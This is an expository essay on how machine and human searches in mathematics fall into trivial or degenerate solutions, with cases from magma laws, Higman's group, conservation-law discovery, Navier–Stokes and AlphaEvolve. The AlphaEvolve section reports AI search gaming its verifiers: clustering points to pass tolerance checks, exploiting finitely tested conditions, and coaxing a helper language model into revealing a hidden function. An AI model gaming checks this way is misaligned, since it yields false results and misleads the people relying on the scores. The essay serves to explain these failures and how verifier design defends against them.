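Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It covers the 4,694 laws that use the magma operation at most four times. The task was to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether every magma that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that more than fifty contributors finished the task on 14 April 2025.

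Of the implications, 8,178,279 are true, including each law's implication of itself, and 13,855,357 are false. Contributors directly proved 10,657 of the true ones and directly refuted 586,925 of the false ones in Lean. The rest follow by chaining implications together or by reversing the order of the operation's inputs.

Contributors used automated theorem provers for much of the work on the true implications. Prover9 can prove all of these implications, and the project also relied heavily on Vampire. Because such programs can have bugs, contributors converted their output into proofs that Lean could check. Language models played a small part. They helped write code, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, but they contributed little to the hardest cases.

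Every refutation required a magma that satisfied one law and violated another. The one-element magma violates no law, so it could not refute anything, and the project needed no rule against it. Contributors searched all 4.3 billion multiplication tables with two, three or four elements, and 524 of these magmas were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications. The roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements were too many to search in full. For sizes from five to eight, model finders such as Mace4 were more efficient.

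The implications whose second law is x = y show which laws have a nontrivial model and which do not. Bolan and colleagues give the size of the smallest one for each law:

| Elements in the smallest nontrivial model | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,136 |
| 3 | 32 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 7 | 2 |
| No nontrivial model | 1,496 |

For almost a third of the laws, then, "find a nontrivial magma satisfying this law" has no answer. This is obvious when x stands alone on the left and does not appear on the right, because changing x changes only the left side, so all elements must be equal. The law x = (y ◊ x) ◊ ((x ◊ z) ◊ z) also has only one-element models, but this is much less obvious. Every known proof was found with a computer, though the project has since made one of them readable.

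The opposite mistake is to end the search too early. One of the two laws whose smallest nontrivial model has seven elements is x = y ◊ (((x ◊ y) ◊ x) ◊ y). The operation x ◊ y = 2x − y on the integers modulo 7 satisfies it, because the right side simplifies to 7y − 6x, which equals x modulo 7. A search that stopped at six elements would find only the one-element model.

Excluding one-element magmas still leaves many degenerate answers. An operation that always gives the same result satisfies every law with the operation on both sides, including the associative law. The operation x ◊ y = x satisfies every law whose two sides begin with the same variable. Both operations can be defined on a set of any size, so requiring a larger set does not exclude them. Of the 4,694 laws, 3,074 have models of every finite size.

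The project also used these degenerate operations as tests. In a side project, Bolan and colleagues looked for single laws that characterise division in groups, like one found by Higman and Neumann. A law cannot characterise group division if a constant operation or x ◊ y = x satisfies it, so they could discard any such law. These and similar tests reduced about 298 million laws to 1.85 million. Further tests left 213, and Prover9 proved that 179 of them characterise group division.

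### When only infinite models remain

For the project's 4,694 laws, a nontrivial model exists only if a finite nontrivial one does. Some longer laws, called Austin laws, have infinite models but no finite models with more than one element, so a finite model finder can never return a nontrivial model of one. In *Trace-Tree Magmas*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) constructed infinite models for laws whose finite models were already known to be trivial, and so identified 28 new Austin laws that use the operation five times.

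Some refutations require an infinite magma, even among the project's shorter laws. For example, x = y ◊ ((y ◊ (x ◊ z)) ◊ z) implies x = (x ◊ ((x ◊ x) ◊ x)) ◊ x in every finite magma. The implication fails on the integers with x ◊ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋. This operation satisfies the first law but violates the second at x = 1, where the right side is 0.

A search of finite magmas can refute nearly all the false implications between laws, but for about 820 pairs of laws it would never end, because no finite magma is a counterexample. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of how language models judge such implications, incorrectly describes finite search as complete for the false ones.

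### Higman's group

In 1951 Graham Higman published a group for which excluding the trivial answer leaves no finite answer at all. It has four generators, a, b, c and d, and four relations:

aba⁻¹ = b², bcb⁻¹ = c², cdc⁻¹ = d², dad⁻¹ = a².

The expression aba⁻¹ is called the conjugate of b by a. Each generator is therefore squared when its neighbour in the cycle conjugates it.

A single such relation has nontrivial finite solutions. On the integers modulo 7, let a be doubling and b be adding 1. Halving a number, adding 1 and doubling the result has the same effect as adding 2, so aba⁻¹ = b². Here a has order 3 and b has order 7. These orders satisfy the constraint that the proof uses, since 7 divides 2³ − 1.

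Monod's *Variations on a Theme by Higman* gives a short proof that the full cycle has no such solution. Suppose four elements of a finite group satisfy the relations, and a has order r. Conjugating b by a squares it, so conjugating r times raises b to the power 2ʳ. Since aʳ is the identity, these conjugations also leave b unchanged, so the order of b divides 2ʳ − 1. The same holds for each neighbouring pair in the cycle.

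If one generator is the identity, its order is 1, so the next generator's order divides 2¹ − 1 = 1. All four are then the identity. Otherwise, let p be the smallest prime that divides any of the four orders. Suppose it divides the order of b; the argument is the same for the others. Then p divides 2ʳ − 1, which is odd, so p is odd.

Let s be the smallest positive exponent for which 2ˢ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Then s divides r, and by Fermat's little theorem it also divides p − 1. It is greater than 1, because 2¹ does not leave remainder 1. So s has a prime factor smaller than p, and that prime also divides r, the order of a. This contradicts the choice of p as the smallest prime dividing any of the orders.

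Caprace (2017), in *Finite and infinite quotients of discrete and indiscrete groups*, uses the symmetry of the cycle to make all four orders equal to some number n. The proof then reduces to the fact that no n greater than 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. He also explains that Higman's group is infinite because it can be built by gluing together infinite groups in a way that keeps them intact.

The problem "Find a finite group generated by four elements with these relations" therefore has exactly one answer, the one-element group, and adding "nontrivial" leaves no answer. If the problem does not require the four elements to generate the group, a solver can offer the two-element group and choose the identity for all four. A checker that tests the relations and counts the group's elements would accept this, for the same reason that Mace4 could give every constant the value 0.

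Small changes to the relations alter the result. Monod notes that with a cycle of three or fewer generators, the relations define the trivial group, so only identity elements satisfy them, even in an infinite group. If the relations cube each generator instead of squaring it, the two-element group is a solution with all four generators equal to its non-identity element, because conjugation has no effect in a commutative group and the cube of that element is the element itself. Glebsky (2016) studies the finite quotients that appear when the exponent is greater than 2 in *p-quotients of the G.Higman group*.

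A natural test for whether a list of relations forces a group to be trivial also fails for Higman's group. The test searches in parallel for a proof that every generator equals the identity and for a nontrivial finite group that satisfies the relations. Neither search ever ends for this group. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) uses the question of whether Higman's group is trivial as an example prompt for a language model. A model that relied on finite examples would find only the one-element group, which would wrongly suggest that Higman's group is trivial.

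Specialists often omit the word "nontrivial". Glebsky calls Higman's group a group "without finite quotients", and Thom (2010), in *About the metric approximation of Higman's group*, uses almost the same words. Both descriptions are literally false, because the one-element group is a quotient of every group.

Higman proved that an infinite simple group with finitely many generators exists by constructing a nontrivial finitely generated group whose only finite quotient is the one-element group. His group has a simple quotient, as every nontrivial finitely generated group does. That quotient must be infinite, since the one-element group does not count as simple. In Lean's evaluation problem *Higman's infinite finitely-presented simple group*, the group must also have a finite list of defining relations. Without the word "infinite", the two-element group, with one generator a and the relation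 a² = 1, would be a correct answer.

### Collapsed examples from automated provers

Provers and model finders also use trivial cases that the wording of the input allows. In the Equational Theories Project, contributors sometimes wanted to tell Prover9 that right multiplication by a fixed element is injective (never sends two different elements to the same one) exactly when it is surjective (reaches every element). This is true in every finite magma.

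If the quantifiers are misplaced, Prover9 parses the first half as "if y ◊ x = z ◊ x for all x, y and z, then any two elements are equal". In most magmas the "if" part is false, so this half is vacuously true. The formula then reduces to the claim that right multiplication is surjective, which may be false. Bolan and colleagues report that mistakes of this kind led to false proofs of the one finite implication the project could not settle.

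Requiring an equation to fail excludes one-element structures, but the result can still be a collapsed structure. *Proving Program Properties as First-Order Satisfiability* (2018) describes a "misleading" session in which Mace4 appears to disprove that addition is commutative. Two elements, 0 and 1, are enough for this to happen. Suppose addition follows the usual rules 0 + y = y and s(x) + y = s(x + y), where s(x) is the number after x, but s leaves both elements unchanged. Every natural number then has the value 0. The element 1 is not the value of any number, so the rules do not determine 1 + 0. If 1 + 0 is 0, addition is not commutative, because 0 + 1 is 1. Requiring every element to be the value of some number excludes this model.

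AI provers find similar gaps. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra exercises translated into Lean, includes an exercise that states, in part, that 1 + p raised to the power pⁿ⁻² is not 1 modulo pⁿ, where p is an odd prime. The AI prover Aristotle refuted the first Lean version with n = 1 and p = 3. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 2 is 0 and the exponent is 3⁰ = 1. The statement then becomes that 4 is not 1 modulo 3, which is false. The corrected version adds a constraint to exclude this case.

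Textbooks contain the same kind of omission. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which evaluates translations of mathematical statements into Lean, lists 18 problematic statements in its test set. One concerns "any proper normal subgroup" and fails for the trivial subgroup because the source omitted "nontrivial". Two others fail when one factor of a product is empty and the other is not compact. A faithful translation of these statements is false and therefore unprovable. A translator who adds the missing condition makes the statement true but departs from the text.

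## Constant and zero functions in machine searches for formulas and solutions

A one-element structure satisfies every algebraic equation, and constant functions nearly do the same for differential equations. A constant's derivatives are all zero, so it solves any equation in which every term contains a derivative. If some terms contain the function itself instead, the zero function usually still works. Programs that search for solutions often adjust a guess to reduce an error, and a constant can have an error of exactly zero.

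### Why reducing the error leads to a constant

Suppose a weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, in units that make its motion x′ = v and v′ = −x. A conserved quantity is a function H of x and v whose value stays the same as the weight moves. If H_x and H_v are the rates at which H changes with x and with v, then H is conserved when

H_x · v − H_v · x = 0

at every point. The energy, (x² + v²)/2, has H_x = x and H_v = v, so the left side is xv − vx = 0.

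A program can square the left side, average the result over many sample points and adjust H to lower that average. The constant function H = 7 gives an average of exactly zero, while a network that approximates the energy always has some small error. Even when H starts far from constant, the search tends towards constants, because scaling down any wrong function reduces its error. For example, the function H = x is not conserved, but 0.001x has a millionth of its squared error.

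One remedy is to fix the scale of the gradient of H, much as one fixes a polygon's diameter. The program rescales the gradient (H_x, H_v) to length 1 at each point before computing the error. The error then depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking H no longer helps. A constant has a gradient of zero, so rescaling it means dividing 0 by 0. Programmers often avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, but here that would make the result 0 and restore the constant's perfect score.

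Other functions of the energy, such as H², still pass. At x = 1 and v = 2, the energy is 2.5 and its gradient is (1, 2), while the gradient of H² is (5, 10), which has the same direction. H² is conserved, but it adds no information beyond H. In a rank test, the program detects this repetition by writing the gradients as rows of a matrix and computing its rank, the number of independent rows. For H and H² the rank is 1 at almost every point, so they count as one law. A constant adds a row of zeros, which does not raise the rank. The test does not determine whether to keep H or H², so the program needs another rule, such as a preference for short formulas.

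### Schmidt and Lipson's test for nontrivial laws

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Schmidt and Lipson tried to find physical laws automatically from motion-tracking recordings of pendulums and of carts on an air track. Their program built random formulas from variables, constants and operations, then repeatedly varied and recombined the best ones.

A machine search for conserved quantities has to reject formulas that are constant, or nearly constant, whatever the data. The expression sin²x₁ + cos²x₁ is always 1, and x₁ + 4.56 − x₂x₁/x₂ simplifies to 4.56. The value of 4.56 + 1/(100 + x₁²) varies, but only between 4.56 and 4.57. A rule against constants would not exclude this formula, though it would seem to be conserved in almost any experiment.

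Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a law to predict how the variables change relative to one another. For two variables x and y, the program estimates the ratio dx/dy from the recording and compares it with the ratio of the candidate's rates of change, f_y/f_x. The third formula fails because it does not contain x₂. It predicts that x₁ does not change as x₂ changes, which is false for a moving pendulum. Multiplying a candidate by 0.001 leaves its ratio unchanged, so scaling a formula down does not improve its match with the data.

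A constant function gives the ratio 0/0. According to the supplement, Schmidt and Lipson discard any sample with a denominator of exactly zero, which for a constant would remove every sample. The score is the negative of the average error, so its highest possible value is 0. A program that adds up an empty list of errors also gets 0, so it needs a further rule that rejects candidates with no samples left.

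The test can also accept functions that are not conserved. For the weight on a spring, the measured ratio dx/dv is −v/x. The energy predicts v/x, which has the wrong sign, while x² − v² predicts the ratio exactly. The value of x² − v² changes during the motion, and the function is a multiple of the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Schmidt and Lipson accept Lagrangians as meaningful descriptions of a system and note that changing the sign in the comparison can switch between the two kinds of law.

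For each system the program returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson selected one by hand. Accuracy usually jumped at a certain length and improved very little beyond it. In all their experiments the formula at that length was an exact known law. The search on the double pendulum took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, found a serious error in the published formula for systems with more than two variables. It allows for the dependence of x and y on each other by adding a term to each part of the ratio. If r is the measured value of dx/dy, the predicted value becomes

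(f_y + f_x · r) / (f_x + f_y/r).

The numerator is r times the denominator, so the prediction equals r for every function f, unless the denominator is zero. A test meant to exclude trivial laws gives almost every function a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had checked the formula on the double pendulum's energy and found that it gave the measured ratio, but almost any other function would have passed too.

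The program did find correct laws, so Hillar and Sommer concluded that it had probably used a different formula, which compares the plain ratio f_y/f_x with the data. With one choice of sign, any function of the energy satisfies that comparison. They suggested that the program found the energy itself because it limited the length of its formulas. *Science* rejected their comment. Schmidt had already written a rebuttal to their earlier note, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009).

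Hillar and Sommer propose a stricter test based on Hamilton's equations, which for the spring require H_v = x′ and H_x = −v′. A constant fails because its H_v is 0 while the weight moves, and H² fails because its rates of change are 2H times the required values. Only the energy, with or without an added constant, passes. However, the test assumes the physics that Schmidt and Lipson wanted to do without, and it works only for measurements in suitable coordinates.

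### Counting independent laws

*Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (2021) excludes constants during training. Its network, ConservNet, receives groups of measurements that share one value of the unknown quantity, and its output should vary as little as possible within each group. The training also adds random noise to the inputs and compares the variance of the output with a target Q. A constant's output has zero variance, so it misses the target by the full amount, and the paper proves that a constant cannot minimise the combined error.

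Most systems have more than two variables and can have several independent laws. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) calls constants trivial conservation laws and notes that a system with one other law has infinitely many. Finding "all" the laws of a system therefore means finding a largest possible set of independent ones. At each point, a law's gradient must be perpendicular to the motion, which leaves D − 1 independent directions in a system with D variables. The spring has two variables, so it can have only one independent law.

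Rank is harder to determine from approximate gradients. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) computes the singular values of the matrix of gradients and counts those above a threshold. These values measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction. Suppose two networks approximate the spring's energy, and their unit gradients differ in direction by a thousandth of a radian. The smaller singular value is then about 0.0007, so with a threshold of 0.0001 the program would report two laws. A much higher threshold could count two independent laws as one.

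Another approach penalises a set of laws whose gradients are not at right angles to one another. *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation* (2023) objects that independent gradients need not be at right angles, so even the correct laws can have a positive error under this rule. The size of the error then does not show whether the program has found real laws. It reports that an earlier method sometimes found far more than the d/2 laws possible in a system with d variables. (That limit applies to laws in involution, a compatibility condition from Hamiltonian mechanics.)

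*Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (2023) found previously unknown conserved quantities in models of atmospheric chemistry and fluid mechanics. It also counts conserved quantities by the rank of their gradients. In one case, the three components of an angular momentum add only two laws to the count, because the third depends on the other 14 conserved quantities.

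The newest work in this line, *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026), distinguishes global conservation laws from local ones, which hold only in part of the space of possible states. Local laws are another source of worthless answers, because even chaotic systems have them. Near any point where a smooth system is not at rest, one can choose coordinates in which all trajectories are parallel lines. Every coordinate except the one along the lines is then conserved, so a system with D variables has D − 1 independent local laws.

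For example, let x′ = −x and y′ = −y, so that both quantities decay to zero. The ratio y/x is conserved wherever x is positive, is not constant, and passes the rank test. But every trajectory approaches the origin, so a continuous function that is conserved on the whole plane must equal its value at the origin everywhere, which makes it constant. A program that samples only points with positive x would report a law, while one that samples the whole plane and excludes constants should report none.

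### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system is stable, meaning that the system stays near its resting state if it starts close enough. V is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves, so a system that starts near the resting state, where V is small, cannot get far away.

The condition that V never increases allows trivial functions. The zero function satisfies it for every system, including x′ = x, where x grows exponentially. V = −x² also satisfies it for that system. Requiring V to be nonnegative excludes −x² but not the zero function, and it still allows functions that leave out some of the variables. For example, if x′ = −x and y′ = y, then V = x² is never negative and never increases, but y still grows without limit. V therefore has to be positive at every point except the resting state.

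For a certificate that covers all starting points, V must also grow without limit as the distance from the resting state grows. Consider x′ = x³ − x and V = x²/(1 + x²)². This V is positive except at 0, and its rate of change, −2x²(1 − x²)²/(1 + x²)³, is never positive. However, a system that starts at x = 2 moves to infinity, and V decreases the whole way because its graph slopes down towards zero beyond x = 1.

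Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to write Lyapunov functions as formulas. Systematic methods for finding global Lyapunov functions exist only for a few special kinds of system. To generate training examples, the researchers first chose a suitable function and then constructed a system whose stability it proves. This keeps the zero function out of the training data, but the model can still output an unsuitable formula, so a checker has to test for positivity as well as decrease.

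A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, as Alfarano, Charton and Hayat note. Any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is another, so exact proofs do not need a fixed scale, but a numerical checker does. The function x² + y² is not a Lyapunov function for the system x′ = −x, y′ = y, because it changes along solutions at the rate 2y² − 2x², which can be positive. Multiplying the function by 10⁻⁷ keeps this rate at or below 2 · 10⁻⁷ on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. A checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would therefore accept the scaled function on that square as proof that the system is stable, although it is unstable.

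### Neural solvers and the zero solution

Eigenvalue problems have the same difficulty. The shape u of a vibrating string satisfies −u″ = λu, with u = 0 at both fixed ends, where λ is an unknown number related to the pitch. On a string of length π, the nonzero solutions are multiples of sin nx, with λ = n², for each positive whole number n. The zero function satisfies the equation for every λ, so training a network only to reduce the error can shrink u to zero with λ at any value.

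The usual condition is that the integral of u² equals 1. A program can enforce this by adding a penalty of w(s − 1)² to the squared error, where s is the integral and w is the penalty's weight. Suppose a function that meets the condition has squared error R. Shrinking the function until the integral is s reduces the error to sR, so the total is smallest at s = 1 − R/(2w), or at s = 0 if R is larger than 2w. R is often large early in training, so if w is too small, the network could minimize the total by shrinking its output to zero before it finds a better shape.

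Requiring u to be 1 at the midpoint would also exclude the zero function, but it would rule out half of the answers, because sin 2x, sin 4x and the other even-numbered solutions are zero there. Requiring a slope of 1 at one end keeps all of the answers.

Searches for singularities in fluid equations involve similar choices. A singularity, or blow-up, is a point where a smooth flow develops an infinite speed or slope in finite time. Burgers' equation, u_t + u · u_x = 0, is a simple one-dimensional model in which faster fluid catches up with slower fluid. To find a blow-up that keeps its shape as it shrinks, one writes

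u(x, t) = (1 − t)^λ · U(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(1 + λ).

The shape U and the rate λ then have to satisfy

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U) · U′ = 0.

The zero function is again a solution for every λ. If U is zero at y = 0, differentiating the equation there gives a slope of 0 or −1. Requiring a slope of −1 excludes the zero function but leaves the straight line U = −y, which also solves the equation for every λ. The line corresponds to the flow u = −x/(1 − t), whose slope becomes infinite at every point at the same time and whose speed grows without limit as x moves away from 0.

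The useful solutions satisfy y = −U − C · U^(1 + 1/λ), where C is positive and λ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. For λ = 1/2, the third derivative of U at 0 is 6C. Setting it to 6 fixes the scale and excludes the line, whose third derivative is 0. But this condition also excludes the solutions with smaller λ, because their third derivative at 0 is 0 too. Limiting growth at large distances excludes the line but keeps these solutions, which grow more slowly than any line.

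The lost solutions are unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the starting flow can prevent them from forming. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) presents several new unstable self-similar solutions to more realistic equations, which describe flow through porous media and three-dimensional flow without viscosity (the Euler equations) in a region with a boundary. It also gives an empirical formula relating the blow-up rate to the order of instability. Researchers expect any singularities in the Euler equations without a boundary, or in the equations with viscosity, to be unstable too, so a normalisation that admitted only stable solutions would exclude the most important ones.

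A small error is evidence of a solution only once the scale of U is fixed. Making a small U a million times smaller reduces the left side of the Burgers shape equation by about the same factor, even if U has the wrong shape. This matters for very precise work such as *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025). It also matters for methods without neural networks, such as *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026), which searches for singularities with adaptive numerical approximations.

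### The conditions in the Navier–Stokes prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe viscous fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions stay smooth. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official problem description, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough. Statement A is that, in fluid filling all of space with no external force, every permitted starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever. Statement B is the same claim for flows that repeat periodically in space. Statements C and D are that, in these two settings respectively, no such flow exists for some permitted starting velocity and force.

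Several simple flows satisfy the equations without any force. In the table, c is a fixed velocity, a(t) is any smooth time-varying velocity that starts at zero, and s(t) is any smooth function of time that is not always zero.

| Velocity | Pressure | Excluded in all of space by | Excluded in the periodic case by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| c, not zero | 0 | Decay of the starting velocity; bounded energy | Nothing |
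| a(t), the same everywhere | −a′(t) · x | Bounded energy | Periodic pressure |
| s(t) · (−x₁, −x₂, 2x₃) | Quadratic in x | Bounded energy | Periodic velocity |

The last two flows can blow up at any chosen time, for example with s(t) = 1/(1 − t). Such a blow-up would not prove C or D, which require that no smooth solution exist for the given start and force. If the fluid starts at rest and no external force acts, zero is always a smooth solution. These flows show that solutions are not unique without further conditions, since a fluid at rest could start to move as a block with no external force.

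Conditions on the starting velocity have the opposite effect from conditions on the solution. Fefferman requires the starting velocity and all its derivatives to decay faster than any inverse power of the distance. Without a decay requirement, C would have a trivial proof, because a constant wind over all of space has infinite energy and no solution with bounded energy can start from it.

If the Navier-Stokes prize problem had required only that the starting velocity be smooth and have finite energy, an example from Tao (2011), *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem*, would have proved statement C. Tao constructs such a velocity for which no smooth solution with finite energy exists, even for a short time. The velocity and its first derivatives are square-integrable, but its second derivatives need not be, and this can make the pressure oscillate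 too much for the solution to be smooth at the initial moment. Tao calls this a technicality, since solutions can still be smooth at later times.

In the periodic case, the original text required a periodic velocity but did not mention the pressure. This allowed the whole fluid to move as a block, because a velocity that is the same everywhere is periodic even when the pressure increases steadily across space. Jormakka (2010), in *Solutions to Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equations for Incompressible Fluids*, used solutions with non-periodic pressure to construct a flow that breaks down. In a later version, Jormakka argued that this solves the prize problem and proposed a correction to the problem statement. However, Jormakka acknowledges in the abstract that such solutions are not unique. A solution that breaks down does not prove D if another solution with the same initial velocity and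 force may continue without breaking down.

Tao showed that this "technical loophole" makes D harder to prove. If the pressure need not be periodic, one can accelerate the frame of reference at will and so remove the force from the problem. He proved that, under the original wording, every periodic flow with a force stays smooth if and only if every periodic flow without one does. Proving D would therefore have required showing that a flow can break down without any force, even though D allows a force.

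An erratum to the prize statement now requires the pressure to be periodic. It mistakenly attaches this requirement to equation (8), which concerns the starting velocity and the force, instead of equation (10), which gives the condition on periodic solutions. Anyone who turns the statement into code has to recognise the mistake. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a Lean version of the problem, applies the requirement to the solution's pressure.

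The Lean version also splits the bounded-energy condition into two parts, requiring that the velocity be square-integrable at each moment and that the energy be bounded. Lean's mathematical library gives an integral the value 0 when the function is not integrable, so a fluid that moves as a block through all of space would have energy 0 and satisfy any bound. The square-integrability requirement excludes this case.

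### OpenAI's proof

In September 2026 OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal AI system and checked the proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups of AI agents received statements A and B and others received C and D. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, becomes thinner and spins faster until its speed is infinite at time 1.

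OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a trivial answer that the conditions on the force exclude. Any incompressible flow that blows up satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is substituted into them. But this force normally becomes infinite too, and Fefferman requires a force that is smooth at all times and decays rapidly. Most of the proof constructs a flow in which the infinite terms cancel, so that the force stays smooth through the blow-up.

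The constructed velocity and pressure are zero outside a fixed bounded region, so they satisfy the conditions at large distances. The energy also stays bounded, because the fast-moving core shrinks quickly enough for its energy to approach zero. OpenAI needs the bounded energy condition to rule out every other smooth solution with the same force. The proof compares any such solution with the constructed one inside a ball of radius R. Because the energy is bounded, the difference is at most a constant divided by R, so it vanishes as R grows. The other solution must therefore blow up too. This comparison places no limit on how the pressure grows.

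Without an energy bound, the prize problem would have to deal with more than fluid moving as a block. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) constructs smooth flows that agree up to a certain time and then differ. These flows are quasi-periodic and fill all of space, so they have infinite energy and fall outside the prize problem.

For D, OpenAI shrinks the bounded region to fit inside a cube and repeats the flow in every cube of a grid. OpenAI notes that the pressure is periodic, as the erratum requires. The uniqueness argument also depends on the erratum, because integrating over one cube removes the pressure term only if the competing solution's pressure is also periodic. Under the original wording, a blow-up caused by a force would not have been enough to prove D, because of Tao's equivalence. Statement C, which is sufficient on its own, does not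 depend on the erratum.

Statements C and D of the problem explicitly allow a force, so using one was not a loophole. They are among the four statements Fefferman included to give solvers "reasonable leeway". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Whether a blow-up can occur without a force remained a separate question. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on a blow-up without a force, with the numerical data for one key step to follow.

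## AlphaEvolve and the scoring of geometric constructions

Geometry problems often require exact conditions, such as two distances being equal or a point lying on a line. A program that computes with rounded numbers can test these conditions only up to a tolerance, and points that nearly coincide can pass the test without being close to a real solution. In 2025 a team of mathematicians applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it was very good at producing false solutions of this kind. The team had to redesign some of the score functions.

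### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind introduced the system in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A language model rewrites programs, and a score function ranks them. In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly used what they call search mode, in which each program searches for a construction. The program starts from the best construction so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. It receives the score of the best construction it finds.

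A single rewrite by the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates being tested. This also makes loopholes easier to find, because an ordinary optimisation routine inside one of the programs will reach a degenerate shape if the scores improve along the way, even if the language model never proposed that shape.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

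Georgiev and colleagues report that the search is sometimes drawn to stable but trivial solutions, and that a cleverly designed verifier is key to avoiding them. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up. Some verifiers were leaky because they tested only finitely many points for a condition that must hold at infinitely many, such as a function being positive everywhere. In another case, a cheap language model answered questions about a hidden function, and the evolved programs learned to phrase their questions so that the model revealed the function.

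### Polygons with equidistant vertices

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, though that distance may differ between vertices. Erdős originally asked the question with three vertices instead of four. Danzer found a counterexample to that version, and Fishburn and Reeds found one that uses the same distance for every vertex.

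In a blog post of 5 November with the same title as the paper, Tao (2025) describes the first attempt at four. The verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location, which made the distances to them indistinguishable.

A simple example, not taken from the paper or the blog post, shows that no fixed tolerance is safe. It starts with an equilateral triangle with corners A, B and C and sides of length 1, and replaces each corner with a cluster of four points. The four points at B lie on a circle around A, the four at C on a circle around B, and the four at A on a circle around C. The points in each cluster are evenly spaced across a width of δ, so neighbouring points are δ/3 apart. The 12 points form a convex polygon, because the boundary turns by about 90° as it enters each cluster and by about 30°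 as it leaves.

The point A is exactly 1 away from all four points at B. The vertices near A are up to δ/2 away from it. Moving from A to one of these vertices changes the four distances by almost the same amount, because the points at B all lie in almost the same direction. Their directions differ by at most δ radians, and the move makes an angle of about 30° with them, so the changes differ by at most about δ/2 · δ · sin 30° = δ²/4.

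| Cluster width δ | Largest difference among the four distances | Divided by the shortest side | Divided by the square of the shortest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 · 10⁻⁵ | 0.0075 | 2.25 |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 · 10⁻⁹ | 0.000075 | 2.25 |
| 0.000001 | 2.5 · 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000075 | 2.25 |

A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² would accept the last of these polygons as a counterexample, and for any smaller tolerance there is a smaller δ that works. (Some vertices have a slightly tighter set of four that includes a point from the third cluster, but those distances also differ by an amount of order δ².)

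In the published version, Georgiev and colleagues first scale the polygon so that the largest distance between two vertices is 1. They then divide each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. As the table shows, dividing by the shortest side alone gives a number that still shrinks to zero with δ, so the search would keep tightening the clusters. Dividing by the square removes any gain from tightening them.

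Fixing the diameter is equally necessary. The error depends only on the ratios between distances, so it stays the same when the whole polygon grows. Without a fixed diameter, making a polygon ten times as large would make its divided error a hundred times smaller.

Even the square arrangement requires an exact test for convexity. If four clusters are built in the same way at the corners of a square, movement within a cluster is almost directly towards or away from the next one, so the angle of 30° becomes 0° and the term of order δ² disappears. The remaining differences are of order δ³, and dividing them by the shortest side squared leaves an error of order δ. This shape is not convex, because the boundary turns 90° on entering each cluster, which already adds up to the 360° that a convex boundary can turn, and the curve within each cluster would need more. But its dents are at most about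 δ² deep. For δ = 0.00001, they are about 10⁻¹⁰ deep and the error after division is about 0.00002, so a convexity test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would let the search approach a perfect score.

The published score does not exclude any genuine counterexample, since an error of zero stays zero after division, but it makes counterexamples with short sides harder to find. If the shortest side is 0.001, the divided error is below 1 only when the original error is below one millionth. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

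### Errors in the printed scores

The error formula in the paper cannot be quite what was intended. For each vertex, the program sorts the distances to the other vertices and selects the four consecutive ones with the smallest total gap. If these are d₁ to d₄ and their mean is d, the printed error is the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d. When all four distances are equal, this gives 1 instead of 0. The formula is unchanged in the third version of the paper, which Georgiev and colleagues posted on 22 December 2025.

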